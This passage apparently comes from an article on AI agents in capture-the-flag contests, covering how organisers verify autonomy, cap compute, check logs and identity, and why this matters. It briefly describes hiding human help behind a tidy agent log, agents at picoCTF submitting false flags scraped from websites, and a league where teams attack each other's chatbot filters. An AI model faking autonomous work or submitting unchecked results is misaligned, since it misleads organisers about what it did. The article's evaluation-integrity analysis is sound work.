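| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

Xi and colleagues don't claim that autonomy caused the higher scores, because teams chose their own way of working, and those able to build an agent probably had more experience. The smaller groups also had only two and three teams, so one unusually good team could have changed the averages a lot.

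They also examined 48 conversations from teams that directed a model. In 29, the model did most of the reasoning, and people typically asked for an answer in fewer than two exchanges. An AI model classified the conversations, and two people who checked 15 of them agreed with it on 12. Letting students use AI therefore doesn't ensure that they practise directing it.

The competition's rules for evidence may be more useful to other organisers than its scores. The challenge files included the correct flags, so submitting a flag did not prove that a team had solved the challenge. Teams that directed a model had to submit their full conversations. Teams with agents had to submit their code and a complete record of what each agent did and saw. Teams that combined the two had to submit both kinds of record and show where a person or an agent took over.

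Over the years, the organisers rejected eight submissions. In a typical case, a program did several correct calculations and then printed a flag that someone had typed into it. In another, a person had given a supposedly autonomous agent the key to the solution.

The scoring also reduced the benefit of buying extra solutions. In 2025, challenges solved counted for only 30% of the score, creativity for 50% and the presentation for 20%. The drawback is that the ranking depends heavily on the judges' taste.

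### What would make results comparable?

If one team solves 15 challenges and another solves 12, an organiser needs at least five kinds of information or control to tell which team has the better agent or the better people. How much the organiser can verify depends on where the agents run.

| Requirement | Entrants play at home | Organisers run the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and tools | Mostly a matter of trust | Verifiable during the run |
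| A cap on computing cost | Verifiable only for accounts the organisers provide | Verifiable, except for the cost of building the agent |
| A log of human interventions | Can expose false claims but can't rule out hidden help | Verifiable if nobody can reach the agent |
| Fresh challenges | Organisers can keep them secret until the start, but can't show that a model has seen nothing similar | The same, though organisers can also block web searches |
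| One entry per entrant | Partly verifiable with identity documents | The same |

Entrants should declare their models and tools, including the exact model version and agent framework, since both of these made a large difference in Tang and colleagues' study. People who play at home can leave a tool out of the declaration, and a log may not show that they used it.

**Computing cost.** If one run of an agent costs $10 and has a 30% chance of solving a hard challenge, a team with $10 has a 30% chance of success. A team with $100 can run the same agent ten times, which raises its chance to 97% if the runs are independent. Organisers could give every team equal credit on the same models, but they can't stop people at home from paying for more. They should also publish how much computing the credit bought, because $100 may buy much more a year later.

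A team that keeps its own log can hide human help by solving a challenge elsewhere and then recording a tidy version. Xi and colleagues could reject logs with unexplained jumps, but a convincing log doesn't prove that nobody helped. Running the agent on an isolated server gives much better evidence that it worked alone. If people are allowed to help, they can do so through a channel that the organisers record.

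A challenge stops being fresh once someone posts the answer, which can happen during the contest. At picoCTF in 2026, some agents found false flags on websites and submitted them unchecked. Some of the agents' owners contested their disqualification or asked the organisers to have the false flags taken down.

**Identity.** One person with many agents could register as 20 teams to get more chances at a prize. The iCTF organisers required each team to have an adviser with a page on their institution's website, and checked the advisers by hand. Codegate asked finalists for identification. According to its rules on CTFtime, BSides San Francisco set no limit on team size because it couldn't have enforced one, but it required winners to have someone on site to claim a prize.

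Checking only the winners takes less effort and protects the prize money, though fake teams can still distort the rest of the ranking. Identity documents can show that 20 accounts belong to 20 people, but not that each person did any work.

### Ranking people or testing a system

How much of this an organiser needs depends on the contest's purpose. At Pwn2Own, contestants break into real products so that the makers can fix them. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that every team used language models somewhere in its work. The maker has to fix a flaw whether a person or an agent found it.

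The same is true when teams test each other's defences. In AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, each team builds a filter for a chatbot and attacks the other teams' filters. The organisers also send a much larger number of harmless conversations, which the filters should let through. An attacker who secretly uses an agent may make the test harder and therefore more informative.

Undeclared AI use can still mislead people about who is able to break a system. If a beginner's successful attack depended on an expensive agent, the developer may overestimate the threat from beginners. Hidden AI use would also spoil a comparison between human and AI attackers, such as the one Hack The Box ran in November 2025. In these cases, organisers need honest declarations even if they allow every tool.

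Undeclared AI help does much more harm to a contest that ranks people, because it changes what the ranking measures. An employer who recruits the fifth-placed player wants to know what that player can do, but the rank may mostly reflect an agent's ability. Asking the player to explain a solution and then solve a variation in person would give better evidence.

In a contest meant only for practice, people who let an agent do everything mainly hurt their own learning. Organisers can reduce the temptation by hiding the public ranking or offering no prizes, which is easier than trying to catch everyone who uses AI.
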